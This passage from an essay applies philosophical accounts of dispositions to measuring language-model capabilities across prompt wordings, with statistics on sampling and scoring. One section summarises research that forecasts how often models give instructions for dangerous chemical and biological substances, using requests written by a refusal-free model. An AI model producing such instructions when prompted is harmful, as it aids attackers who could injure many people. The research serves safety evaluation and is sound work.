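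Vetter also objects to the reading on which the object would have a high probability of breaking. Whether the object ever breaks makes no difference on this reading, so the account seems to describe a disposition to have a high chance of breaking rather than a disposition to break. This objection is weaker than the one from simplicity, because if the worlds are distributed in line with the chances, an object with a high chance of breaking breaks in a high proportion of them. The two descriptions will then rarely differ in which things are fragile.

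### Chance and unspecific stimuli

In *Minkish dispositions*, Hajek describes two ordinary ways a fragile glass can fail to break when struck. Whether it breaks may be a matter of chance, or the glass may have a strong spot, covering perhaps a tenth of its surface, that can withstand a blow. Either way the glass might survive, so on his view it is false that it would break if struck. He calls such dispositions minkish, with "mi" for "might", and thinks most fragile glasses are fragile in this way.

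The two ways are independent. One glass may have the same 90 per cent chance of breaking wherever the blow lands. Another may be almost certain to survive a blow on its spot of strength and almost certain to break if struck anywhere else. "If someone struck it, it would have a high chance of breaking" is false of the second glass, because the blow might land on the spot, so adding "probably" to the simple conditional doesn't repair it. Appealing to the fact that most nearby blows miss the spot replaces the single conditional with a proportion of cases, as PROP does.

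Hajek lists Manley and Wasserman's analysis among those that minkish dispositions threaten, and he cites Vetter for the reason. Only chance causes the trouble, because PROP already allows for the failures that a spot of strength causes in some C-cases.

*Minkish dispositions* also raises a worry about circularity. "Probably" has to refer to an objective chance, and on one leading account objective chances are propensities, which many philosophers regard as dispositions that come in degrees. Analyzing dispositions in terms of chances might then explain dispositions by dispositions. This is less of a worry for a language model, because the sampling procedure calculates a probability for every token, and the chance of a correct answer can be calculated from those probabilities.

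### Two models with the same number of successes

A language model can fail in both of Hajek's ways. Imagine 100 equally weighted wordings of one multiplication question. Model X always succeeds on 50 of them and never succeeds on the other 50. Model Y succeeds half the time on every wording. X's failures depend entirely on the wording, as the second glass's survival depends on where the blow lands. Y's failures depend entirely on chance. Their success rates depend on what counts as a case and as a success:

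| What the tester counts | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings on which the model is certain to succeed | 50% | 0% |
| Wordings on which its chance of success is at least 0.4 | 50% | 100% |
| Runs in which it succeeds | 50% | 50% |

The top row applies PROP with "would" and treats each wording as a case. The middle row uses "would probably", with 0.4 as the threshold for each wording. The bottom row follows Vetter. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 would reduce Model Y's result in the middle row from 100 per cent to zero, but Model X's result is the same for any threshold above zero.

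Manley and Wasserman describe a case as a scenario that settles everything causally relevant. For software, this points towards counting each run as a case. Sampling programs generally take their random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed. With the same seed and exactly the same computation, the model writes the same answer to a prompt every time. The seed is therefore causally relevant, so a case has to include it, and each case then has one outcome. Someone who treats a wording as a case needs a reason to leave out the seed. One possible reason is that users choose their words but usually not the seed.

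The difference between the models also matters to users. Someone who gets a wrong answer from model Y can send the same text again and will probably succeed within a few attempts. With model X, sending the same text again never helps, but rephrasing it often does.

### Success rates for each question

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, studied the same structure one level up, with questions in place of wordings and wordings in place of runs. They define the accessibility of a question as the probability that a model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen wording with the same meaning. Everything else, including the system prompt, tools, sampling settings and scoring rule, stays fixed. In symbols, with D_q as the distribution of reasonable wordings of question q:

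A_q = probability that the model succeeds on a wording drawn from D_q

Since nobody knows D_q, the team estimates A_q as the share of tested wordings that the model answers correctly, weighting each wording equally. This is PROP's proportion for a single question.

Two other measures describe what happens when a model faces k randomly chosen wordings of the same question. Access@k is the probability that it succeeds on at least one, and Reliable@k is the probability that it succeeds on all of them. The model fails on one wording with probability 1 − A_q and on all k with probability (1 − A_q)^k, so averaging over questions gives:

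Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A_q)^k

Reliable@k = average of A_q^k

When k is 1, Access@k and Reliable@k both equal the average accessibility. As k grows, Access@k approaches the share of questions the model can answer in at least some wordings, and Reliable@k approaches the share it answers in every wording.

A narrow model that solves half the questions in every wording and the other half in none has an average accessibility of 0.5, and so does a broad model that solves every question in half its wordings. For five wordings, the narrow model has an Access@5 and a Reliable@5 of 0.5. The broad model has an Access@5 of 1 − 0.5^5, or 0.969, and a Reliable@5 of 0.5^5, or 0.031. The broad model is much better if one success in five attempts is enough, for example because a program can check the answers, but the narrow model is much better if all five answers have to be right.

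Faghih and colleagues prove a condition under which such a reversal must happen. For each level τ between 0 and 1, they calculate the share of questions whose accessibility is at least τ. Plotted against τ, these shares form a falling curve, and the area under it is the average accessibility. If two models have equal averages and their curves cross once, the model whose curve is lower before the crossing and higher after it has a Reliable@k at least as high as the other's and an Access@k no higher, for every k. Its accessibilities are more spread out towards 0 and 1, which raises Reliable@k, the average of A^k, because A^k curves upwards as A increases. The same spread lowers Access@k, the average of 1 − (1 − A)^k, because that function curves downwards.

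### What the study found

The team used six benchmarks and 18 to 21 models on each, not counting versions of the open Qwen3 models with a built-in reasoning mode switched on. Each benchmark had 106 to 902 questions, with a median of seven to ten wordings per question. The table gives the median model's score in per cent. A brittle question is one that a model answers correctly in some wordings but not in others. Each column has its own median, so the brittle share isn't exactly the difference between the two columns before it.

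| Benchmark | Original wording | Every wording | At least one wording | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 2.9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 19.7 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 | 23.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 | 37.0 |
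| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 | 23.5 |

SimpleQA has few brittle questions only because the models fail most of its questions in every wording. On the other benchmarks, the median model's result depends on the wording for a fifth to more than half of the questions. The median model's result on the original wording was the opposite of its result on most wordings for 15.3 per cent of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3 per cent of MMLU questions.

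These differences hardly affect the overall ranking of the models. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement on which 1 means identical order, was 0.90 to 0.99 between the ranking by the original wording and the ranking by average accessibility. But the differences matter when models are close. On the five benchmarks other than SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points. In 62 of these pairs (53 per cent), one model scored higher on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5.

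That figure partly follows from how the two measures are defined. For any A, 1 − (1 − A)^2 plus A^2 equals 2A, so Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average accessibility. If two models have exactly the same average, whatever one gains on Access@2 it loses on Reliable@2, and any difference produces a reversal. So we should expect frequent reversals among nearly tied models. The size of the gaps is more informative. Large reversals are real but uncommon. In 11 of the 118 pairs, both gaps were at least two points, and in eight of those both were statistically significant.

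The largest such difference was between two models from Meta on MMLU. LLaMA-3 8B and its successor LLaMA-3.1 8B had average accessibilities within 0.1 points of each other, but LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 (95 per cent confidence interval 6.3 to 13.8) and 9.3 points lower on Access@5 (5.8 to 12.8). On BFCL, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B also had nearly the same average, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points higher on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points lower on Access@5. The difference affects how many attempts a model needs, because a question with accessibility A takes 1/A attempts on average to get the first success. Among the questions each model could solve, Qwen-3 1.7B needed 1.92 attempts on average and GPT-5.4-Mini needed 1.50, but Qwen-3 1.7B could solve more questions.

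The scores that companies usually report can also hide such differences when a model changes. The team compared results before and after 119 changes, such as moving to a larger model, switching on its reasoning mode or using a program to improve the prompt. On GSM8K, each of the ten moves to a larger model raised the share of questions solved in every wording by more than it raised the score on the original wording. On MMLU, switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on the original wording by 6.2 points but lowered the share of questions it solved in every wording by 4.4 points. Averaged over six sizes of Qwen3, the score on the original wording fell by only 3.0 points, while 25 per cent of questions became more accessible and 32 per cent became less accessible.

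### Rewording against resampling

In most of the study, the models answered each wording once, always choosing the most likely token. A model that answered at random, like model Y, would also appear brittle, even if the wording made no difference. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with four models (GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B) on about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7.

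They measured how often two runs disagreed, meaning that one was right and the other wrong, when the wording was the same and when it was different. Model X would never disagree with itself on the same wording and would disagree about half the time between wordings. Model Y would disagree half the time in both comparisons. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, runs disagreed significantly more often when the wordings were different. On TruthfulQA, for example, two runs of Qwen-3 8B disagreed in 6.6 per cent of comparisons with the same wording and in 17.2 per cent with different wordings. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it answered only about 1 per cent of questions correctly, so its runs could rarely disagree.

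Running five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A test that only repeats one wording therefore underestimates what users can get from a model by rephrasing and overestimates how consistently the model will work for people who phrase the question differently.

Chance still explains some of the brittleness. Even when a model always chooses the most likely token, small variations in the computation can change its answer. The team retested four models on the GSM8K questions with identical settings, including Qwen-3 8B both with and without reasoning. Between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of the results for individual paraphrases changed. One changed result is enough to alter a question's estimated accessibility, so the estimate rose or fell for between 5.5 and 11.6 per cent of questions. The median brittle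 share on GSM8K is only 19.7 per cent, so some of the brittle questions are probably brittle because of this variation and not because of their wording.

Some of the paraphrases may also be faulty. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, following instructions to change the structure or adopt a tone such as formal, casual or polite. The team discarded versions that shared more than 80 per cent of their words with the original. GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and a separate program that tests whether one text implies another then checked that the meaning was the same. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 96.9 to 98.0 per cent of 1,072 pairs from three of the benchmarks. If the 2.3 per cent disagreement on GSM8K represents faulty paraphrases scattered at random, a question with six paraphrases has a 13 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.977^6). Not every faulty paraphrase would make a model fail,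 but some questions may look brittle because a paraphrase changed their meaning.

The wordings are all in English, and Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that they only approximate how real users write. They also point out that testing more wordings can turn an always-solved or never-solved question into a brittle one but not the reverse, so the brittle shares are lower bounds for this kind of paraphrase. The results may not carry over to stronger models, since the open models have at most 32 billion parameters, the OpenAI models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4-Mini, and none of the flagship models of 2026 were tested.

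### Does the extra level explain anything?

Vetter asked what a second level would explain. One answer is the effect of trying again. Suppose a user picks one of the 100 wordings at random and runs it five times. Model X succeeds at least once with probability 0.5, and model Y with probability 0.969. If the user instead picks five different wordings and runs each once, the probabilities are 0.972 for X and 0.969 for Y. The models' success rates for each wording explain why they differ greatly when users repeat a wording but hardly at all when users rephrase. Their shared success rate of 50 per cent over all runs can't explain this.

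Faghih and colleagues describe the difference with two numbers. Repeatability, D, is the probability that a model that has succeeded on one wording of a question will succeed on another. Breadth, B, measures how evenly the model's successes are spread over the questions. If A is a question's accessibility, then D = (average of A^2) / (average of A) and B = (average of A)^2 / (average of A^2), so B times D is the average accessibility. The narrow model has B = 0.5 and D = 1, and the broad model has B = 1 and D = 0.5.

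The experiment with repeated runs also shows that grouping runs by wording isn't arbitrary, because runs of the same wording resemble each other more than runs of different wordings do. A model's success rate on a wording is therefore a fact about how it responds to those words, whereas its success rate on each day of the week would presumably explain nothing.

This is an explanatory benefit, but it comes from the chances themselves, not from the second threshold that Vetter objected to. A rule that accepts any wording with at least a 0.4 chance of success gives model Y the same score, 100 per cent, as a model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on every wording, though users would notice the difference between them.

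Vetter could give the same explanation without changing her analysis. Besides the disposition to answer the question correctly however it is asked, a model has a narrower disposition for each wording, to answer correctly when asked in exactly those words. Model X has 50 of these narrower dispositions to the highest degree and lacks the other 50, while model Y has all 100 to a middling degree. The degree of each is a proportion of runs, and a tester needs only one threshold to decide whether the model has it. So the evidence favours recording a success rate for each wording, which a tester couldn't recover from a single proportion over all runs, but it doesn't show that the meaning of "disposed" involves two thresholds.

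## Estimating the proportion from a sample of prompts

When a prompt space contains millions of wordings, nobody can record a success rate for each one. A tester who can do only a few hundred runs has to estimate the proportion from a sample, as a pollster estimates a country's views from a thousand interviews.

### The procedure

Suppose the capability is again multiplying 412 by 367. The tester goes through seven steps:

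1. State the task and the admission rule. Here the model has to find the product without a calculator, and the rule admits any English text that a competent person would take as a request for it.
2. Generate candidate wordings. People can write them, a language model can paraphrase a few starting prompts, or a program can combine interchangeable parts.
3. Check every candidate against the admission rule and discard those that fail.
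4. Fix the weights.
5. Draw a random sample of wordings in line with the weights.
6. Run the model on each wording and score the outputs.
7. Report the success rate with an interval for its likely error, and the spread of results across wordings.

*SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for multi-document tasks, generates and samples prompts automatically. It lists possible values for each of five prompt features, and a program builds each test set by picking values uniformly at random.

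The check in step 3 is easier when the changes are small. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) pairs 677 school mathematics problems with altered versions. In 341 pairs only the characters' names differ, and in 336 only the format of the numbers does, such as "60 percent" for "60%". The researchers discarded any pair in which the change made the problem ambiguous. Changes this small rarely introduce mistakes, but they cover little of the variety in how people write. Free paraphrases cover more of it, but more faulty wordings get past the check. If 2 per cent of the wordings are faulty and a model that would otherwise score 95 per cent fails on all of those, its measured rate is 93.1 per cent, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

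The tester sets the weights before seeing the results, because a tester who knows the results can choose weights that make a preferred model look better. The tester can still draw as many prompts from a rare group as from a common one, provided the calculation gives each group its fixed weight. This leaves enough prompts in each group to estimate it separately.

### Wordings and runs

With a budget of 100 runs, the tester could run ten wordings ten times each or 100 wordings once each. Let p_i be the model's chance of success on wording i, and p the average of these chances over the whole space, which is the success rate the tester wants. The estimate can miss p because the sample happened to contain easy or hard wordings, or because the model was lucky or unlucky in its runs. Each of these has a variance:

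V_b (between wordings) = average of (p_i − p)^2

V_w (within wordings) = average of p_i (1 − p_i)

The average of R runs on wording i varies around p_i with variance p_i (1 − p_i) / R. Since p_i itself varies around p with variance V_b, the average result for one randomly drawn wording has variance V_b + V_w / R. Averaging over K independently drawn wordings divides this by K:

variance of the estimate = V_b / K + V_w / (K × R)

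The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true rate roughly 95 per cent of the time.

Suppose model X always succeeds on half the wordings and never on the rest, while model Y succeeds half the time on every wording. Suppose also that 100 wordings are a small part of the space.

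| | V_b | V_w | Standard error, 10 wordings × 10 runs | Standard error, 100 wordings × 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.25 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.05 |
| Model Y | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

X gives the same result every time it is run on the same wording, so running it ten times on each of ten wordings yields only ten independent observations. The interval for X is about 31 points either way with ten wordings and 10 points with 100. For Y, the interval is the same whether the 100 runs use ten wordings or 100.

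For any model, if the total number of runs N is fixed, the variance of the estimate is (R × V_b + V_w) / N, where R is the number of runs per wording and V_b and V_w are the variances between and within wordings. This grows with R unless the wording has no effect, so it is best to spread the runs over as many wordings as possible, even if each wording gets only one run. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that one run gives the least information about a query when the chance of success is near one half. That matters when judging a single query, but the errors on 100 different wordings largely cancel in the average.

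The advice assumes that a new wording costs no more than another run. If someone has to write and check each wording, some repetition pays off. When a wording costs c times as much as a run, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

R = √(c × V_w / V_b)

The repeated runs in Faghih and colleagues' study can be used to estimate the variance within wordings (V_w) and between them (V_b). The probability that two runs disagree is twice the variance. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's runs disagreed 6.6 per cent of the time on the same wording and 17.2 per cent on different wordings. Half the first rate gives a V_w of about 0.033, and half the difference between the rates gives a V_b of about 0.053. If each checked wording cost nine times as much as a run, two or three runs per wording would be best.

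With only one run per wording, a tester cannot tell whether the mix of successes and failures comes from differences between wordings or from variation between runs of the same wording. The tester could separate the two by running a small part of the sample several times.

Treating all the runs as independent is a mistake in any design. With ten runs on each of ten wordings, it would give a standard error of 0.05 for model X, a third of its true value. The remedy is to average the runs for each wording, then divide the standard deviation of those K averages by the square root of K.

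### Estimating many templates cheaply

A benchmark adds questions as another source of variation. If every question goes into the same template, adding questions doesn't reduce the error from relying on that template, so it is better to use different templates for different questions. Each template is then used with only a few questions, and a poor template could look good because its questions were easy.

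Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, solved this with a method from educational testing. Imagine a table with 100 templates as rows and the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU as columns. Each cell is 1 if the model answers that question correctly in that template and 0 if not. Filling the table takes 1.4 million runs. Their method, PromptEval, fills a small share of the cells and predicts the rest. The simplest version gives each template i an easiness θ_i and each question j a difficulty β_j, and assumes:

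probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

A question of difficulty 0 has a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer in a template of easiness 0 and a 73 per cent chance in one of easiness 1. Each template is sampled about equally often, as is each question. A program finds the values of easiness (θ) and difficulty (β) that best fit the filled cells. A template's estimated score combines its actual results with the predictions for its empty cells. In more elaborate versions, θ depends on features of the template's text, such as colons or dashes, so results for one template also help estimate the scores of similar ones.

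Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks for which they had complete tables, so they could compare the estimates with the true scores. On MMLU, with 15 open models, PromptEval estimated the spread of scores over the 100 templates using as many runs as two to four templates would take in full. For a single task, 200 runs were usually enough to estimate the median, but the extremes took more. The extremes matter to anyone who follows the team's suggestion to read the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get.

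The simplest formula assumes that a template that makes one question easier makes all of them easier. Real templates often help with some questions and hurt with others, as happened when the template changed for Gemma-2 on GPQA. The predictions for single cells can then be badly wrong even when the average for each template is nearly right. The method also takes the list of templates as given, so its spread reflects variation within that list, not across the ways people write prompts.

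### How many wordings are enough

A tester who knows V_b can calculate from the variance formula how many wordings to use, but V_b usually isn't known in advance. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring it on a cheap model first. It calls a sample of n prompt variations reliable if the chance that its average misses the true average by more than a margin ε is below δ, and the same holds for its variance. It suggests ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so at least nine samples in ten should have an average within one percentage point of the true average.

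The tester then defines the space of prompt variations, such as different instructions, option labels and spacing, and runs a reference model on 100 random draws from it. The tester treats the average score over those 100 draws as the true value. For each smaller number n, the tester checks how much averages over n draws differ from that value, and chooses the smallest n for which the difference is nearly always within ε. The tester then runs every model in the comparison on n variations and reports the median scores and the spread.

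Lior and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B with three benchmarks. The number of prompt variations needed differed between benchmarks and between models. Llama-3.1-8B needed more than Llama-3.3-70B, so the number found for a small model can safely be used for a larger one, at least within that family. The scores of several models also overlapped so much that the choice of prompt could have put any of them ahead.

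The published variances allow a rough check of whether 100 draws are enough. If the averages follow a bell curve, the number of variations needed to keep the error within 0.01 nine times out of ten is about 27,000 times the variance. In 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the variance was 0.001 or less, so about 27 variations would be enough. In the worst combination it was 0.0051, which would require about 138 variations, more than the recipe's 100 draws. The recipe may not reveal this shortfall. If the smaller samples come from the same 100 draws, their averages must approach the reference average as n nears 100, whether or not 100 draws are enough.

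*Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) uses similar resampling to find how many prompts give a stable estimate of a different quantity, a model's instability. It draws between 4 and 128 prompts from TruthfulQA, 500 times at each sample size. These prompts appear to be separate questions rather than wordings of one question, so the result would help in choosing how many questions a benchmark needs, but not how many paraphrases of each.

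### Scoring errors that look like sensitivity

A large sample doesn't help if the scoring rule makes more mistakes with some prompts than with others. Let s be the true success rate with a template, f the share of correct answers that the rule rejects, and g the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

measured rate = s (1 − f) + (1 − s) g

Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly with each of two templates, and the scoring rule never accepts a wrong answer. With one template the model writes just a number, such as "151,204", and the rule accepts every correct answer. With the other it writes a full sentence, and the rule rejects 40 per cent of the correct answers. The measured rates are 90 and 54 per cent, though the model does equally well with both.

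Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method, since much of it disappeared when a model judged written answers. When the scoring compared the probabilities of the listed options, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template alone, and changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models.

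The team checked whether the judge itself had caused the stability, for instance by accepting almost anything. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as judge gave nearly the same averages and rankings on ARC-Challenge. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a conventional program that simplifies expressions and tests whether they are equal gave results as stable as the judge's, so carefully written rules can replace a judge. People also marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and their verdicts closely matched the judge's. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73 per cent of the questions and depended on the template for the rest.

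These judges could see the correct answer. Judging is harder without it, and *Black-Box Reliability Certification* warns that a judge's bias is difficult to estimate unless someone has already labelled the right answers. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 prompts for judging open-ended responses from four models of similar ability. The ranking of the four models changed under 36 per cent of the prompts, so tests of this kind need to sample the judge's prompts as well.

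Scoring by probabilities is also sensitive to the wording of the *answers*, which better templates can't fix. The option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer, and an option in unfamiliar words gets a low probability even if the model has learned the fact.

To isolate this effect, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one set of models on a large English corpus and another on a machine translation of that corpus into Spanish, at sizes of one, three and eight billion parameters. The English models scored 2.7 to 3.8 points higher on MMLU, with each set tested in its own language. The team also trained a small English model on text that had been translated into Spanish and back. It scored 4.4 points below the ordinary English model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a passage, though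 the two models' training texts differed only in phrasing.

Their remedy, ParaEval, has a language model write up to five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, and gives each option the probability of its most probable version. On MMLU, the gaps between English and Spanish models fell to about half a point. On HellaSwag, the small English models ended up 1.3 points apart, with the back-translated one ahead.

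The test doesn't seem to have closed these gaps by becoming worse at telling models apart, since the MMLU score rises by 7.7 points from the smallest to the largest English model under either method. It is less certain that the models have identical knowledge, because translation loses some content and part of the original gap could have been real.

ParaEval, however, uses the best phrasing of each answer option, so it doesn't estimate PROP's proportion. Janeiro and colleagues chose the best phrasing because they want to know whether the model has the knowledge in any form, and they say that an average would instead measure robustness across phrasings. Their method is therefore closer to Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability. It doesn't raise every score, because the wrong options also appear in their best phrasing. The smallest English model lost about two points on ARC-Easy,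 apparently because some wrong options had been clumsily phrased, which made them easy to reject.

### Shifting scores and steadier rankings

Even with reliable scoring, rewording a prompt can shift all the models' scores in the same direction. *AlienBench* asks models to imagine a creature and counts how many of ten of its features differ from those of animals on Earth. The result is an average from 0 to 10 rather than a success rate, but the same reasoning about samples applies. One of the benchmark's five rewordings asked the model to "picture an organism" instead. All ten models scored higher with this wording, by 2.4 points on average, but their ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.88).

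Across all pairs of wordings, the median rank correlation was 0.75, and a model's score typically differed by 1.21 points. Some of this difference is due to chance. Under the basic prompt, the scores of a single model's descriptions have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so two averages of ten descriptions would differ by about 0.6 points, about half the measured difference, even if the wording had no effect. "Organism" also covers fungi and bacteria, so this rewording may be a slightly different request, and the admission rule would have to specify whether it counts.

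Because of these shifts, comparing scores from different wordings can be misleading. Grok 4.7 scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 under both the basic prompt and the "organism" wording, but comparing Grok's 4.56 on the basic prompt with Opus's 6.57 on the "organism" wording would put Opus well ahead. *AlienBench* therefore recommends always using its exact prompts. Testing all the models on the same sample of wordings protects the comparison equally well, and it also shows which differences depend on the wording. For example, Ministral 3 14B came first under the basic prompt and three of the rewordings, but Mistral Large 4 came first under the other two, by 1.5 points in one case.

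Rankings change less across prompt templates when the models' scores are far apart and average over many questions. When Maia Polo and colleagues averaged scores over all 57 subjects of MMLU, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best of their 15 models with every template. Within a single subject, most models' scores differed by around ten points between their best and worst templates. A buyer choosing a model for one subject would therefore be relying on a much less stable score than the overall one.

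### Rates too small to show up in a sample

Sampling works well for rates like 50 or 90 per cent. For rare behaviour, such as a model giving instructions for making a dangerous substance, the sample may contain no instances. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of about 3/n. After 300 prompts without an instance, the tester can conclude only that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

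If a test of 300 prompts produces no instances, a million prompts of the same kind could still produce nearly 10,000. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts would not appear in a test of 300 prompts 99.7 per cent of the time, but would appear about 100 times in ten million prompts. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million randomly sampled prompts without an instance.

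Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* studies it in small models. The tester deliberately draws prompts likely to bring out the behaviour, then divides each result by the ratio of the prompt's chance of being drawn to its weight in the space. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up a hundred-thousandth of the space, and 20 of 1,000 such prompts bring out the behaviour. They contribute 0.02 × 0.00001, or two in ten million, to the overall rate. A search for failures gives a proportion only once the tester knows the weights of the prompts it finds.

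Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate instead in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A prompt that fails to bring out the behaviour in one run may still have a small chance of doing so in the next. They measure this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each test prompt. They can often calculate the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities, even when it is too small to show up in repeated runs.

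They then look at the prompts with the highest probabilities, because much of the risk in a large deployment comes from those. Let q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Under an assumption from the statistics of extreme values, q(n) follows a simple rule for large n, with constants c and k:

−log q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log q(n) by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds that the top 1 per cent have a probability of at least 10^−8 and the top 0.1 per cent at least 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Another tenfold increase takes it to 4.5, and the next to about 3.4. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst prompt would be expected to succeed about once in 2,400 tries, though no prompt in the test came close to that rate. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten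 highest probabilities in the test set.

For their main test, the team had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of four Anthropic models, they used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000 requests. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86 per cent did when the team used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest ones.

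A factor of ten is a wide margin, but randomly sampling 900 prompts would usually have found nothing. The forecasts also rest on ten prompts, so a different test set can change them noticeably, and the assumption about extreme values may fail beyond the range the team could check.

They also assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and so that the tester has the weights right. In the main test, a model following fixed instructions wrote the requests, rather than people who learn from each refusal and try something new. If a more effective way of asking spreads online after the test, the sample won't have included prompts that use it, and the extrapolated curve won't account for them.

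## How large the proportion must be, and whether a proportion is the right measure

PROP requires a *suitable* proportion, and Manley and Wasserman let the context determine what is suitable. A payroll office may reject a model that gets 95 per cent of its sums right, while a regulator may worry about one that gives instructions for making a nerve agent in response to one prompt in 100,000. So neither could tell from the exact proportion alone whether the model has the capability.

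### Suitable for what?

Becoming violent on a third of evenings is enough for Fred to count as disposed to become violent. Vetter uses fragility to show how widely the proportion can vary. If fragility is the disposition to break when dropped, every relevant case is a drop, and an ordinary fragile thing might break in at least 70 per cent of them. But Manley and Wasserman also suggest that fragility may simply be the disposition to break, with no stimulus condition. The relevant cases then include every situation a glass could be in, and in most of them it stands safely in a cupboard. Vetter thinks a fragile glass would plausibly break in less than 1 per cent of these.

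For example, suppose that one situation in 1,000 involves a drop, and that a glass breaks in 70 per cent of drops and a saucepan in 0.1 per cent. Across all situations, the glass breaks in 0.07 per cent and the saucepan in 0.0001 per cent. The glass is still 700 times as likely to break, so it ranks as more fragile, but neither would meet a threshold suited to drops. Similarly, if one prompt in 500 asks for a multiplication, a model that always multiplies correctly gives a correct product for only 0.2 per cent of all prompts.

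Vetter thinks that this flexibility makes "a suitable proportion" nearly empty as an account of what disposition words mean. Semanticists often explain words about possibility as quantifiers over possible situations, so that "must" covers all the relevant situations, "can" requires at least one and "probably" requires most. A suitable proportion can lie almost anywhere between one situation and all of them, so it does little to distinguish disposition words from the others. "Probably" is vague too, but people's judgements about what is probable change with their judgements about what happens in most cases. Nobody has independent judgements about which proportions are suitable. The first answer that comes to mind, that a proportion is suitable if it makes the ascription true, doesn't help because it assumes we already know whether the ascription is true.

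A defender of PROP can compare "disposed" with "tall". No single height makes things tall, since a tall jockey is much shorter than a tall tower. The word still has a meaning because speakers know which things to compare. Likewise, a thing might be disposed to do something if it would do it in a clearly higher proportion of cases than other things of its kind. Fred meets this standard because most people are violent on hardly any evenings, and the glass meets it, even at 0.07 per cent, because most household objects break far less often.

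Comparison works less well for capabilities. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 33 per cent may beat both guessing and every other model, but few people would say that it can do the task. A model that scores 97 per cent when the others all score 99 per cent is below average, but it can plainly do the task. A standard for capabilities has to come from something else, most obviously what people intend to do with the model.

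### A user, a developer and a regulator

Manley and Wasserman want the link between dispositions and conditionals to explain how beliefs about dispositions guide action. This suggests that a proportion is suitable if it is large enough to justify the action that depends on the claim. For the claim "this model can find the security flaw in this program", let p be the proportion of sensible wordings of the prompt that lead the model to find the flaw.

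A programmer asks the model once and relies on the answer. If a correct answer saves her one hour and a wrong one loses her nine, asking is worthwhile only when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 9, where p is the probability of a correct answer, so p must exceed 0.9.

A developer builds a tool that asks the question in up to ten randomly chosen wordings and automatically checks each answer. The tool finds the flaw with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the proportion of wordings that succeed. For this probability to be at least 95 per cent, p must be at least 0.26.

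If a regulator considers an even chance of success too high for an attacker who has time to try 1,000 wordings, the threshold is the proportion p at which 1 − (1 − p)^1000 equals one half, or about 0.0007.

| Who makes the claim | What they rely on | Smallest suitable p |
|---|---|---|
| User | One unchecked answer | 0.9 |
| Developer | Ten checked attempts, 95 per cent success | 0.26 |
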